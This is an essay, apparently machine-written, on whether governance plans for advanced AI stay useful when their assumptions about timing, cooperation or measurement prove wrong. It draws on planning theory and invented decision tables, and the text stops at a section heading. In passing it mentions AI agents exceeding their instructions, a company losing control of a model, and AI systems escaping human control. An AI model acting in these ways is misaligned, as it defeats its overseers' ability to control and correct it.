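# Are governance plans for advanced AI still useful when their assumptions turn out wrong?

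## What these plans assume, and what it means for a plan to be useful

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company rules and agreements between states. A growing part of it concerns advanced AI, which includes systems that could do most intellectual work as well as human experts, and superintelligent systems, which would far outdo people at nearly everything. Nobody has built a superintelligent system yet, so anyone who plans for one has to guess how soon it will come, which governments and companies will cooperate, and which rules an inspector could enforce. Many of those guesses will be wrong, and some already are. How useful a plan remains after that depends on its purpose and on what people would have done without it.

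### Plans, forecasts and recommendations

A plan is a stated set of connected actions that people intend to take under assumed circumstances. Planning is the work of making, testing and revising a plan, and it can leave people with knowledge, contacts and equipment even if they lose the document. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a recommendation is a claim about what someone should do.

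Advice can be good even if the forecast that came with it was wrong. Events can refute a forecast directly, but a recommendation fails only if some other course would have done better. If an official expected superintelligence in 2030 and it arrived in 2040, they may still have been right to train inspectors in 2027.

Plans for advanced AI take four main forms. The first is the statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. The second is the company safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments, or promises to take a stated protective measure if an AI system shows a stated capability. The third is the proposed treaty. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* sketches an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An independent body would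 inspect computing facilities and monitor the training of large models, and states would jointly impose sanctions on violators. (An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that begins once AI systems do AI research themselves.) The fourth is the scenario plan, a year-by-year story of what people should do, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

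These forms differ in how hard they are to abandon. A statute binds companies until legislators amend it, whereas a company can rewrite its own framework and a scenario binds nobody. Lock-in is the difficulty of changing course once people have spent money on a plan, written it into law or staked their reputations on it.

Authors often combine forecasts and recommendations in one document. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to separate them. It published *AI 2027* as a forecast, "not a recommendation or exhortation", and *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Neither label fully fits. The group starts its role-playing exercises in April of the AI 2027 story because that is the last point at which the story still feels to the group anything like a robust prediction. Kokotajlo said in July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI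 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that everything in *AI 2040* is a prediction except the key recommendations. More precisely, most of it is a conditional forecast, describing what the group thinks would happen if governments took its advice.

A reader can easily mistake a plan's predictions for its recommendations. In *AI 2040*, the American government pays its citizens a dividend from the wealth that AI produces, and pays foreigners a smaller one. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run, but he and his colleagues made the foreign payment smaller because they thought politicians would. He concedes that they could have marked such predictions more clearly.

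Some mixing of forecasts and advice is probably unavoidable, because to recommend an action, an author has to predict when someone would take it and what would happen next. The AI Futures Project also limited itself to proposals that governments might conceivably accept, so its advice also depends on a guess about politics. The Centre for Future Generations made a smaller claim for the AI scenarios it published in July 2025. They are meant to clarify how different assumptions about progress and the concentration of power lead to different policy problems, without predicting a single outcome.

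### Five ways an assumption can fail

Parikh's essay pairs each strategy with the conditions under which it could work. Under what he calls dominance, one country gets far ahead and uses its lead to make AI safe and to deter others, which requires the secrets of AI research to spread slowly. Under immunization, societies harden themselves against attack while AI spreads widely. Immunization looks better the faster AI spreads, so no single world suits both strategies. An agreed pause also has narrow conditions, because progress must be slow enough for society to react but fast enough that people notice the change instead of getting used to it. Parikh allows that governments could combine strategies or move from one to another, but at least one strategy's assumptions will turn out wrong.

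Not every false assumption matters. James Dewar, who worked on planning methods at the RAND Corporation, called an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. Finding these assumptions in advance is a large part of planning. Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises everyone in AI policy to say when they are making an assumption and to think through what follows if the opposite is true. It doesn't ask them to stop making assumptions, since governing in anticipation relies on them. It also warns that policy assumptions are rarely neutral and tend to serve somebody's interests, which is one reason people may be slow to give them up.

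The failures fall into five kinds:

- Timing: events come earlier or later than the planners expected. The international deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029, while Kokotajlo now puts even odds on the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028.
- Technology: the systems develop differently from what the planners supposed. Chatham House gives the case of a policy that depends on steady growth in AI performance, which could do harm if performance flattens.
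- The behaviour of other actors: a rival, partner or company does not play its part. A joint slowdown needs China's consent, and Kokotajlo himself calls any major deal with China unlikely.
- Political authority: the people who were to carry out the plan lose power, or never had enough. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, governments held AI development back for a couple of years until a new administration took office and let go of the brakes.
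- Measurement: a chosen indicator stops tracking what it stood for. The research group METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, but the best systems have outgrown its tests, so a rule tied to that number would have lost its gauge.

These kinds of assumptions overlap. If a capability arrives two years early, it may also arrive under a government that doesn't know the plan exists.

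### Five uses of a plan

Whether a failed assumption makes a plan useless depends on what people wanted to use it for. The obvious use is to guide someone's actions, but there are four others.

- Instruction, or telling people what to do: engineers can look up in a company's safety framework which safeguards they need before they release a model.
- Analysis, or finding problems: in the same AI Futures Project game, before the new administration took office, the players had restricted computing power without opening research to outside view, and they learned that this left them with little progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.
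- Preparation, or building capacity in advance: engineers could start now on devices for verifying what a data centre is doing, before any treaty calls for them.
- Coordination, or aligning several actors: American and Chinese inspectors who work from one agreed list of data centres can each check the other side.
- Influence, or changing what others want or expect: Parikh reports that people sometimes change the direction of their work, or drop a project, because of something he or another writer put on the internet.

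A plan's instructions seem the most vulnerable to a wrong assumption. An order to begin inspections in 2029 is little help if the danger comes in 2028. Verification devices might still be useful under a domestic law if treaty talks collapse, but only if someone designed them to be flexible enough. Analysis can stay useful even if the whole scenario that prompted it turns out wrong, as long as the problem it identified is real.

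Each of these five uses can also cause harm. People may keep following instructions written for circumstances that no longer exist. Money spent on preparation makes it harder to change course, and a thorough analysis of the wrong danger can persuade a government that it has dealt with the right one. Coordination spreads a mistake to everyone who takes part. Influence is perhaps the least predictable of the five, because anyone can read a published plan. A rival who reads a plan for dominance, for example, has a new reason to race.

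### What Eisenhower meant

People who defend planning under uncertainty often quote President Dwight Eisenhower. The Eisenhower Library records that he told the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957 that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", and said he had heard the line long ago in the Army. According to Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), he had used a version in a 1950 letter, where he credited an unnamed "very successful soldier" and referred only to peacetime plans. A war correspondent for the London *Daily News* had already written in 1877 that plans are worthless once fighting has begun, but said nothing in favour of planning.

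The blog post *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces the passage around the sentence. Eisenhower told his audience that before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth, Kansas, set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne in France. Reformers thought this silly and brought in maps of places where an American army might plausibly fight, including Leavenworth itself and Gettysburg. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

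He concluded that an emergency, which is by definition unexpected, will not happen the way anyone has planned for it. The first step, he said, is therefore to throw the plans out of the window and start again. But he added that people who haven't been planning can't start to work, "intelligently at least", because they lack the long familiarity with the character of the problem that planning gives.

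The saying holds both that the document has no value when the emergency comes and that the work of producing it has great value. Evidence can support either claim without the other. Testing the claim about the work would mean comparing people who had planned with people who hadn't, after both had thrown the document away. Testing the claim about the document would mean giving it to only some of a group of equally practised people. The Leavenworth story doesn't test either claim. It shows that the reformers guessed wrong about where the Army would fight, but Eisenhower did not compare the officers who had trained on the Gettysburg maps with those who had trained on the French ones.

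Not all practitioners agree with Eisenhower that plans are worthless. A blogger with years of experience in both military and city planning, who reposted Quote Investigator's history of the saying, called the saying catchy but inaccurate. Armed forces keep contingency plans on file, test them in exercises, revise them and bring them out as a crisis approaches. City plans are even more stable, because city planners have no enemy trying to destroy their work. Eisenhower's argument was about emergencies, and much of AI governance, such as a law with a schedule of dates, isn't emergency planning.

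Kokotajlo answers doubts about *AI 2040* with a variant of Eisenhower's saying, "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". WIST (2010), a collection of quotations, traces this wording to Richard Nixon's 1962 book *Six Crises*. The saying applies less well to AI because Eisenhower was urging his listeners to plan for problems they might have to solve themselves. Outside researchers write many of the plans for advanced AI, and the officials who would have to act may never have taken part. If all the value lies in the planning, most of it stays with the researchers. A president who takes office in 2029 and inherits only the document needs the document itself to be useful.

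### Useful compared with what

Kokotajlo gave that answer when his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked why the world couldn't just muddle through. She pointed out that arms control agreements grew piecemeal over some 40 years, in response to particular crises and with no blueprint. He agreed that any success with AI would probably come by muddling through as well, but thought the odds of success depended heavily on how much people had prepared. Both expect improvisation, so they disagree only about how much earlier planning adds to it.

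Calling a wrong plan useful means comparing it with an alternative, and there are at least three. One is to have no plan and let events take their course. Another is to improvise, responding to events as they come with the attention and money that would have gone into planning. A third is a better plan, which might rest on different assumptions or on fewer of them.

Whether a wrong plan counts as useful can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a dangerous AI system arrives two years earlier than a plan assumed. On an invented scale out of 100, doing nothing scores 20, sticking to the outdated plan 40, and improvising 50. A plan whose measures begin at a warning sign, whenever that appears, scores 70. The outdated plan is 20 points better than doing nothing but 10 points worse than improvising. Its regret, the gap between its score and that of the best available choice in the same future,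 is 30. A wrong plan can also be worse than doing nothing. For example, a government that pursues dominance because it wrongly believes it has a long lead may only speed up a race that it then loses.

Real cases don't come with scores, and people who work on advanced AI often face deep uncertainty, meaning that they don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, the model of the system or the value of the outcomes. They can still say what they are comparing a plan with, but often they don't. Critics tend to compare a plan with an ideal one, while its authors tend to compare it with doing nothing, so both may be right.

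Whether a plan survived is easy to observe, but it is poor evidence that the plan was useful. Legislators can postpone a law's main duties, and a company can rewrite its safety framework under the old title, so the plan survives without the measures that people were counting on. Other plans last because nothing has tested them yet, because their wording fits any outcome, or because lock-in makes them too hard to drop. An abandoned plan may also have been useful, if Eisenhower was right that planning helps even when the plans get thrown out the window. Better evidence would be something that a particular person or government did sooner or better because of the plan, along with some reason to think that they wouldn't have done it anyway.

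## What planning theory says about plans that are not carried out

Town planners and economic planners have argued for decades about how to tell whether a plan made any difference, because governments have ignored so many of their plans. They mostly argue about sewers, housing and growth rates, but judging a governance plan for AI involves the same comparison between what happened and what people would have done without the plan.

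### Small steps instead of a plan

The best-known alternative to planning comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom 1959), he imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. To do this thoroughly, the administrator would list every value at stake, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then list every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls, work out where each would lead, and pick the one that yields the most value.

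Or he could aim mainly to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind and ignore the rest for now. He would compare the few policies that occurred to him, most of them small changes to what the government already does. He would expect to get only part of what he wanted, and to repeat the process as conditions changed. Lindblom called the thorough method "root" and the modest one "branch", or muddling through.

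The two methods also treat values differently. *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah teaching notes, says that root planners settle their goals before they analyse policies, while branch planners choose goals and policies together. The branch method seems closer to how people could think about AI. Few officials could say in the abstract how much economic growth they would give up for a given reduction in risk, but most could say whether they would accept a three-month delay to one particular model.

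Lindblom argued against the root method, which relies on a comprehensive plan, and for the branch method, which proceeds by small steps. *Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment in the journal that first published his paper, concludes that his argument against the root method has held up well. That argument rests mainly on the limits of what individuals can think through, and an official regulating a new AI system has those limits too. But showing that nobody can draw up a comprehensive plan doesn't show that small steps work better.

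Small steps work only if their results are visible before the next step is due and people can correct their mistakes. A rule that makes companies label AI-generated pictures probably meets both conditions, since legislators can change the wording next year if the labels confuse people. A decision to let a company publish the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers needed to run it, fails the second condition because nobody can recall the copies. Séb Krier's more recent case for trial and error in AI policy depends on the same conditions.

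Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), distrusted comprehensive plans for a different reason. They called most public policy problems "wicked", meaning that the problems have no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can declare them solved, and that their solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong. People who blame crime on poverty and people who blame it on weak policing disagree about what the problem is, so they won't agree on what would solve it. Every attempt at a solution also has lasting effects, so a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then put everything back.

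That last point also counts against Lindblom, as Rittel and Webber said. For example, an office that computerises a clumsy procedure makes a small improvement, but it may also make the procedure harder to get rid of.

Parts of AI governance are wicked in this sense, because people who worry about lost jobs, about terrorists with AI tools and about AI systems that escape human control disagree about what governance is for. Other parts are closer to ordinary engineering. For example, engineers can tell when they have settled whether a device can report how many chips a data centre is running. Most of Rittel and Webber's objection doesn't apply to a plan for building that device, though somebody still has to decide what to do with the reports.

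### Wildavsky's objection

*If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing* (Wildavsky, 1973) is a harsh critique of planning that focuses on national economic plans. It defines planning as control of the future, so a government that tries to control the future and fails has only attempted to plan.

By that standard he found almost no successes. He thought France the most favourable case, because it was rich, kept the same planners in post, set targets only for the major sectors and left firms free to ignore them. France still missed the targets in its first four plans. Japan grew faster than planned. Four official plans between 1955 and 1971 projected annual growth of 5, 6.5, 7 to 8 and 8.2 per cent, but the economy grew at about 10, 10, 11 and nearly 13 per cent in the years for which he had figures. He didn't think the plans were guiding that growth.

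Wildavsky's account of how people defend planning against such a record is more useful for AI plans. Some say nobody tried hard enough, so the remedy is more planning. Others say the plan was only ever a starting point for revision. Wildavsky replied that constant revision is hard to tell apart from how governments already make decisions: "Some call this adaptive planning; others call it muddling through." Still others defend the process itself, and he joked that they were praising planning "for how it goes about not doing it." They say the process teaches officials to look further ahead, produces data and brings trained economists into government.

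Eisenhower and Kokotajlo both defend planning this way. Wildavsky objected that no outcome could refute this defence, because it says planning worked even when the plan doesn't come true, since everyone learned something. Such a defence doesn't help a government decide whether to pay for a plan. Wildavsky wanted planners to answer an economist's question instead: what value does planning add, or what happened that would not have happened without it?

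Wildavsky is right about the process defence in its vague form. But an auditor could count new data and newly hired economists. Wildavsky assumed that defenders of planning would refuse to make specific claims about them. That may have been fair to the defenders he knew, but people can defend planning this way without refusing.

His definition is also too strict, as one of his own examples shows. In it, one plan sets a growth target of 4 per cent and the economy grows by 3 per cent, while another sets a target of 10 per cent and the economy grows by 6 per cent. If the plans caused the growth, the second missed its target by more but produced twice as much growth.

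He is more convincing about the drawbacks of planning, which planners rarely consider. Officials may put off acting until the plan is ready, and planners tend to prefer a few large projects to many small ones that might do more good. He thought some poor countries drew up plans mainly because American aid donors asked for them. Planning also takes up the time of able people. If only a dozen people in a government understand advanced AI and all of them are assigned to write a strategy, none will be free to test the models.

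### When a plan can pay

Lewis Hopkins, who taught urban planning at the University of Illinois, thought that writers on the subject had got stuck. They either described ideal plans that hardly ever exist, or took the impossibility of ideal plans as proof that plans are never useful. In *Plans for Urban Development*, the opening chapter of his book *Urban Development: The Logic of Making Plans* (2001), he asked when an ordinary, partial plan is worth making. A plan in his sense identifies a decision that somebody should make in the light of other decisions, and it can pay if four conditions hold. One of his examples is a town that may expand its sewage works:

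- Interdependence: the value of one decision depends on others. A bigger sewage works is worth more if the new roads go to the same places as the pipes.
- Indivisibility: nobody can take the decision in tiny steps. Adding capacity in one large piece is much cheaper than adding it house by house.
- Irreversibility: undoing the decision is costly. The town can't move the works, or the pipes that run to it.
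- Imperfect foresight: nobody knows the future completely. The town has to build long before most of the new households arrive, without being sure how many will come.

A town choosing a colour for its park benches hardly needs a plan, since it can paint one bench, see what people think and repaint it if they dislike it.

Muddling through works worst under Hopkins's conditions, because nobody can take an indivisible decision in small steps or easily correct an irreversible one. If Hopkins is right, he and Lindblom disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of decisions.

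Decisions in AI governance are clearly interdependent. Hopkins describes a strip of land between the Illinois towns of Champaign and Mahomet. If Mahomet zones its end for industry while Champaign zones for housing, neither may get what it intended, and a developer can play the two towns off against each other over which will annex a site. Countries that write rules for the same few AI companies are in a similar position, as is a company that slows down for safety while its rivals carry on.

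Foresight is imperfect for advanced AI too, perhaps more so than a planner would like. Hopkins adds that people's intentions have to be at least partly predictable, because otherwise fitting today's decision to tomorrow's makes no sense. People who plan for advanced AI often can't predict what the next government will want.

Some decisions are harder than others to divide into steps or to reverse. An inspection treaty that leaves out a large AI power may achieve little, and chip makers have to design a tracking feature into a whole generation of chips or do without it. But a regulator can begin with one company. Legislators can repeal a reporting requirement, but nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. So Hopkins's argument supports planning for treaties, chips and the release of dangerous models. It gives much less support to a comprehensive national AI strategy if officials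 could adopt most of its measures one at a time and change them later.

Hopkins's own example was a narrow plan for the land between Champaign and Mahomet. It largely left out schools and social services, and dealt with one area where several linked decisions were coming up. He thought the time to plan is just before the first such decision, especially if that decision will be hard to reverse.

The conditions that make a good plan valuable also make a wrong one harmful. If a town builds its sewage works for growth to the north and then grows to the south, it might have done better with temporary tanks. *Planning or Improvisation* (2020), a chapter on the design of governance strategies, recommends tentative plans with room for testing and adjustment, because big schemes that rest on brittle assumptions are more likely to fail. This is good advice where people can follow it, but a decision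 that can't be split into smaller steps leaves little room for testing.

Planners can plan without committing yet, and sometimes the right plan is to wait. *Vain foresight* (Kaza, 2018) cites work on land at the edge of cities, where unstable prices can make it best to leave a plot empty because building now would rule out denser building later.

### Whether people carried out the plan, or only used it

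The usual way to judge a plan is by conformance, meaning whether people carried it out and got the results it described. From the late 1980s Andreas Faludi and his co-authors proposed judging plans by performance instead. A plan performs if people use it when they make later decisions, even if they decide to depart from it.

Kaza explains the difference with two navigators borrowed from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. The European navigator draws a course before she leaves and corrects any drift from it. The navigator from Truk, an island group in the Pacific, keeps a destination in mind and responds to wind and currents as they come. If a storm drives the European off course and she finds another way to the same port, her plan fails at least half of the conformance test because she didn't follow it. It still does well on the performance test if she used it to work out the new route. If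 her employer sends her to a different port mid-voyage, most of the plan is useless on either test. A wrong guess about when a dangerous AI system will arrive is often like the storm, whereas a new government with different aims is more like the change of port.

Performance is a reasonable test for advice but too lenient for promises. Suppose a company promises not to release a model with a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place. The capability appears, and the managers discuss the plan for an hour, then release the model without the safeguards. The plan passes the performance test because they used it in a later decision, but people who relied on the promise did not get the safeguards. Conformance still seems the right first test for statutes and if-then commitments. Kaza accepts something close to this, since he agrees that outsiders can monitor firm commitments.

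For most other plans, Kaza rejects conformance as a measure. He thinks performance falls short too, because it assumes a single decision-maker and a process that a researcher can observe. In Providence, Rhode Island, public and private bodies made 20 plans for the city centre from the late 1950s on, and by the mid-2000s they had carried out only a few of the proposals. Later plans reused ideas from earlier ones, and some of those ideas were gradually built. It is hard to credit any one plan with the results, but Kaza thinks the early plans were worth making because they shaped what came after. In New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, the city council and the state's recovery authority both adopted three rebuilding plans that contradicted each other. Nobody could have carried out all three, so how a researcher judges planning there depends on which plan they pick.

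His best example is Atlanta, where a project to imagine the city's future took up the time of more than 1,000 people, at an estimated cost of $4.4 million. One evaluation concluded that it did little to change the status quo. A later study found that alliances formed during the project had helped create a regional transport authority, which wasn't in the plan and which the participants hadn't discussed.

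If the later study is right, that was a real benefit. But Kaza moves towards the position that Wildavsky attacked, because he counts a plan as used if people follow it, amend it, fight it or turn it against its makers. The Campo Band, a Native American nation in California, agreed after long deliberation to host a landfill. The plan had influence, but not the kind its makers wanted, because it gave neighbours something to organise against and they stopped the landfill. Kaza also defends cities' climate targets, which cities rarely meet, by arguing that the outcome might have been worse without them. He may be right, but Wildavsky would ask how anyone could tell whether the targets had made a difference.

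### Results that nobody planned

Atlanta's transport authority is close to an example of emergent strategy, as the management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters described it in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985). They treated a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. A strategy is deliberate if somebody intended the pattern and then produced it, and emergent if the pattern formed without anyone intending it. They expected most real strategies to fall between the two. If several AI companies, each for its own reasons, let outside testers examine a model before release, they may create an industry custom that none of them intended.

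Emergence makes it easy to misjudge a plan. Planners can take credit for a pattern that would have formed without them, and a critic can dismiss a plan that nobody adopted even though its ideas appear throughout what people did. To check either judgment, a researcher needs a dated copy of the original plan, because a document that people keep revising as they go will end up matching what they did.

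The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect planning to help even if people improvise nearly everything afterwards. In *How Planning Helps*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he grants that people rely too much on complicated plans, perhaps because plans impress others. The law often excuses a firm from blame for a harm it had planned to prevent, even if the plan didn't work. But he thinks trial and error needs planning too. To learn from their attempts, people have to track what they varied and what counts as success, and trying to plan gives them a better idea of what to track. They don't have to know in advance which way to adjust anything.

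On this view, an AI plan could be wrong about every date and still be useful because it got officials to record, say, how often AI agents exceed their instructions. Hanson thought it was too early to do much about AI risk, so a few people should work out what to track while everyone else waited for concrete failures to fix. That advice assumes that the early failures will be small enough to recover from. Planning could also harm trial and error if it settles on the wrong indicators and people spend years collecting data they don't need. Hanson's claim can be tested, though, by comparing what a plan told people to track with what turned out to matter.

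### What failure would look like

Hopkins had already begun to answer Wildavsky in *How plans work*, an extract from the same book. It separates five ways a plan can affect decisions and gives each its own measure of effectiveness. An agenda, or list of things to do, is effective if people do them. A policy, which Hopkins defines as an if-then rule, is effective if officials apply it consistently without reopening the argument each time. A vision is effective if it changes what people believe, and a design is effective if somebody builds it. A strategy sets out what to do next depending on what has happened so far, and it is effective if people keep their decisions linked and use new information in time.

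These measures make some failures visible, but most of them show only that a plan had an effect. Wildavsky's question also calls for a comparison with people who had no plan. For the five uses of a plan, these results would count as failure:

| Use | The plan failed to help if |
|---|---|
| Instruction | the people it addressed ignored it, or followed it and did no better than similar people without one |
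| Analysis | the problems it described weren't real, or people who never saw it spotted them just as early |
| Preparation | nobody used the staff, equipment or contacts when the need came, or newcomers got going just as fast |
| Coordination | each party did what it would have done without knowing the others' intentions |
| Influence | the people it was meant to persuade didn't change what they believed or did, or moved the other way |

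The test also needs a deadline, because if a plan can pass when one of its ideas is built 40 years later, as in Providence, almost no plan will fail. And it has to weigh the plan's benefits against the resources spent on it and the work the planners would otherwise have done.

Suppose a government trains 50 inspectors for an AI treaty that is never adopted. Two years later, a domestic company loses control of one of its models. If the inspectors are checking the company's data centres within a week, and a similar country with no inspectors needs three months, the plan helped even though its main assumption was false. If both countries need three months, the plan failed as preparation, even if the inspectors say they learned a lot.

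Because no two countries are quite alike, a comparison like this gives evidence but not proof. Researchers can add to that evidence by finding out which documents officials had in front of them when they decided, though Kaza thinks doing this properly would require close observation of the people involved. If the emergency that a contingency plan was written for never happens, nobody learns whether the plan would have worked.

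Planning theory also doesn't establish how often plans would pass. A decision can meet all four of Hopkins's conditions and still produce a plan that nobody reads. Wildavsky claimed that planning has failed everywhere people have tried it, but he based this on whether national economic plans hit their targets. Kaza chose his cases, most of them American, to show that plans can be useful when nobody carries them out. Neither took a sample of plans, so their work is no basis for estimating how likely another plan is to pass.

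## Decision models: when a wrong plan is better than no plan

Decision models can't supply that estimate either. But they can show how likely a plan's assumptions must be for the plan to be worth making, and which features make a plan more valuable when its assumptions fail.

### An invented example

Suppose a government is considering a plan in which it and a rival power inspect each other's largest data centres. It thinks three futures are possible. In the first, which the plan assumes, AI advances quickly and the rival cooperates. In the second, AI advances just as quickly but the rival refuses. In the third, AI advances more slowly, so the danger doesn't arrive in the period the plan covers. The government gives these futures probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These numbers and all the scores below are invented.

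The government has three options. It can make no plan and respond to events. It can adopt a rigid plan, which puts all the money into the joint scheme through contracts that are expensive to break. Or it can adopt a reusable plan, with inspectors and equipment that would also work in a purely domestic scheme, and with fixed dates for deciding whether to continue. Each option is scored by how much better or worse it does than having no plan, so having no plan always scores 0, even if events turn out badly.

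| Option | Assumed future (0.2) | Same technology, no cooperation (0.3) | Slower technology (0.5) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Rigid plan | 60 | −20 | −15 | −1.5 | 30 |
| Reusable plan | 40 | 10 | −3 | 9.5 | 20 |

The expected value is the average score, with each future weighted by its probability:

- Rigid plan: 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−15) = 12 − 6 − 7.5 = −1.5
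- Reusable plan: 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 8 + 3 − 1.5 = 9.5

An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best score in each future (60, 10 and 0). The regrets are 0, 30 and 15 for the rigid plan; 20, 0 and 3 for the reusable plan; and 60, 10 and 0 for having no plan. A cautious government might choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret.

Both rules rank the reusable plan first, even though its main assumption has an 80% chance of being false. Expected value ranks no plan above the rigid plan, but the regret rule reverses that order because it doesn't use probabilities. Having no plan could mean missing out on 60 points, and that loss counts the same under the regret rule whether the assumed future has a 20% chance or a 1% chance. At 1%, if the other two futures kept the same relative odds, the rigid plan's expected value would be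 about −16, and the regret rule would still rank it above no plan. The regret rule is useful to people who can't agree on the odds, but it is a poor guide for people who have good reason to think a future is very unlikely.

### How likely the assumed future has to be

Let p be the probability of the assumed future, and keep the other two in the ratio 3:5. Their probabilities are then ⅜(1 − p) and ⅝(1 − p), and the expected values become:

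- Rigid plan: 60p − 16.875(1 − p) = 76.875p − 16.875
- Reusable plan: 40p + 1.875(1 − p) = 38.125p + 1.875

The rigid plan beats no plan when 76.875p > 16.875, or when p is above about 22%. It beats the reusable plan when 38.75p > 18.75, or when p is above about 48%. So a rigid plan can be worth making even when it is probably wrong, if the gain from being right is large enough.

The government's estimate of 20% is just below the first threshold. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI treaty to within two percentage points, so this example gives little reason to prefer no plan to the rigid plan. The case for the reusable plan over the rigid plan is more robust, because the estimate would have to more than double to reverse it.

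### Reusable parts and lock-in

The reusable plan scores 20 points lower than the rigid plan in the assumed future, which lowers its expected value by 4 points. It scores 30 points higher if the rival refuses to cooperate, which adds 9, and 12 points higher if technology advances slowly, which adds 6. Overall, its expected value is 11 points higher than the rigid plan's.

Those gains depend on the plan being flexible in practice. If the inspectors and equipment were useless without the rival, and the plan scored −20 in that future, its expected value would fall from 9.5 to 0.5. If they were reusable but officials ignored the review dates, and the plan lost 15 points in the slow future, its expected value would be 3.5. If both went wrong, it would be −5.5, which is lower than the rigid plan's.

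Most of the rigid plan's losses come from lock-in. The plan has an expected gain of 12 and an expected loss of 13.5, so cutting the loss by a ninth would make the plan as good as no plan. Cancellation clauses, or renting offices instead of building them, might reduce the loss by that much.

### What it is worth to wait, or to find out more

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose the government could hold the rigid plan in reserve and launch it only once the assumed future had clearly arrived. If the delay did no harm, this would score 60 with a probability of 0.2 and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 12, which beats even the reusable plan. But the reusable plan would be better if starting late reduced the benefit by more than about a fifth, which could easily happen if inspectors take two years to train.

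*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using the technology, while one that runs a pilot learns something and can still decide later. The pilot has value only because it changes what the company can do when it decides.

The paper also cites a warning that putting off part of a decision doesn't always create an option. For an option to exist, the decision-maker needs a real right to act later, a limit on losses and a real decision to make. Review dates in an AI plan could easily fail the last condition, for example if the agency that employs the inspectors also decides whether to keep them.

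According to *Metis AI* (2026), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to change course has value when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. The paper argues that expected-value calculations usually give this too little weight because they treat the decision as a single event. That criticism is fair when a calculation leaves out later choices, but an analyst can include them. In the example, the review dates are why the reusable plan loses only 3 points if technology is slow. Option value can also favour acting early. If a government waits while companies sell a million chips without tracking devices, it can no longer track those chips.

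The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the expected outcome. With a perfect forecast, the government could pick the best option in every future, for an expected value of 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. That is 5.5 points more than the reusable plan, so no forecast could be worth more than 5.5 points. If the rigid plan and no plan were the only options, a perfect forecast would be worth 12 points. A reusable plan therefore partly makes up for not having a good forecast.

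Accurate information is worth nothing to a decision-maker if it wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a forecaster could tell the government only whether the second future, with fast technology and no cooperation, was coming. The government would choose the reusable plan after either answer, so it shouldn't pay for the forecast. A forecast of whether the assumed future was coming would be worth 4 points, because the government would switch to the rigid plan if the answer was yes.

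### Assumption-Based Planning

Payoff tables don't help people discover which assumptions a plan depends on. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps for testing a plan that already exists:

1. List the assumptions and pick out the load-bearing ones. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but it would have operated in much the same way without them, so this wasn't load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was. The researchers found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, and eight of them were unstated.
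2. Find the vulnerable ones, meaning those that a plausible event could break within the planning period. The question is what could happen, not what will.
3. Choose signposts, which should be unambiguous and hard to fake.
4. Choose shaping actions, which are meant to make an assumption hold, or sometimes to make it fail if the planners would prefer that.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption to fail. The researchers recommend imagining in detail a world where it already has.

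For the second step, the researchers told 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter, without asking them to predict any.

In a later book with the same main title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the last two steps using the example of driving an unreliable car to a dinner date. Taking the car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case the first one breaks down is a hedging action.

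The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and his co-authors retell the story of Shell, which was considering a huge gas platform in the North Atlantic when prices were high. Its planners imagined a reformed Soviet Union selling cheap gas to Europe, so Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided overpaying for oil fields. After oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. But this is one success, told afterwards, and Shell used its own scenarios rather than RAND's method.

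Dewar and colleagues admitted that nobody could prove a planning method's worth in the short term, or by following one plan, unless a competing plan ran alongside it. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful, a test that Wildavsky would have rejected. In his book, Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans assumed in late 2000 that the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out, but the market fell before the company had fully considered that the boom might end. The benefit was modest, since Dewar says the company was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised either.

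### Applying the method to one AI assumption

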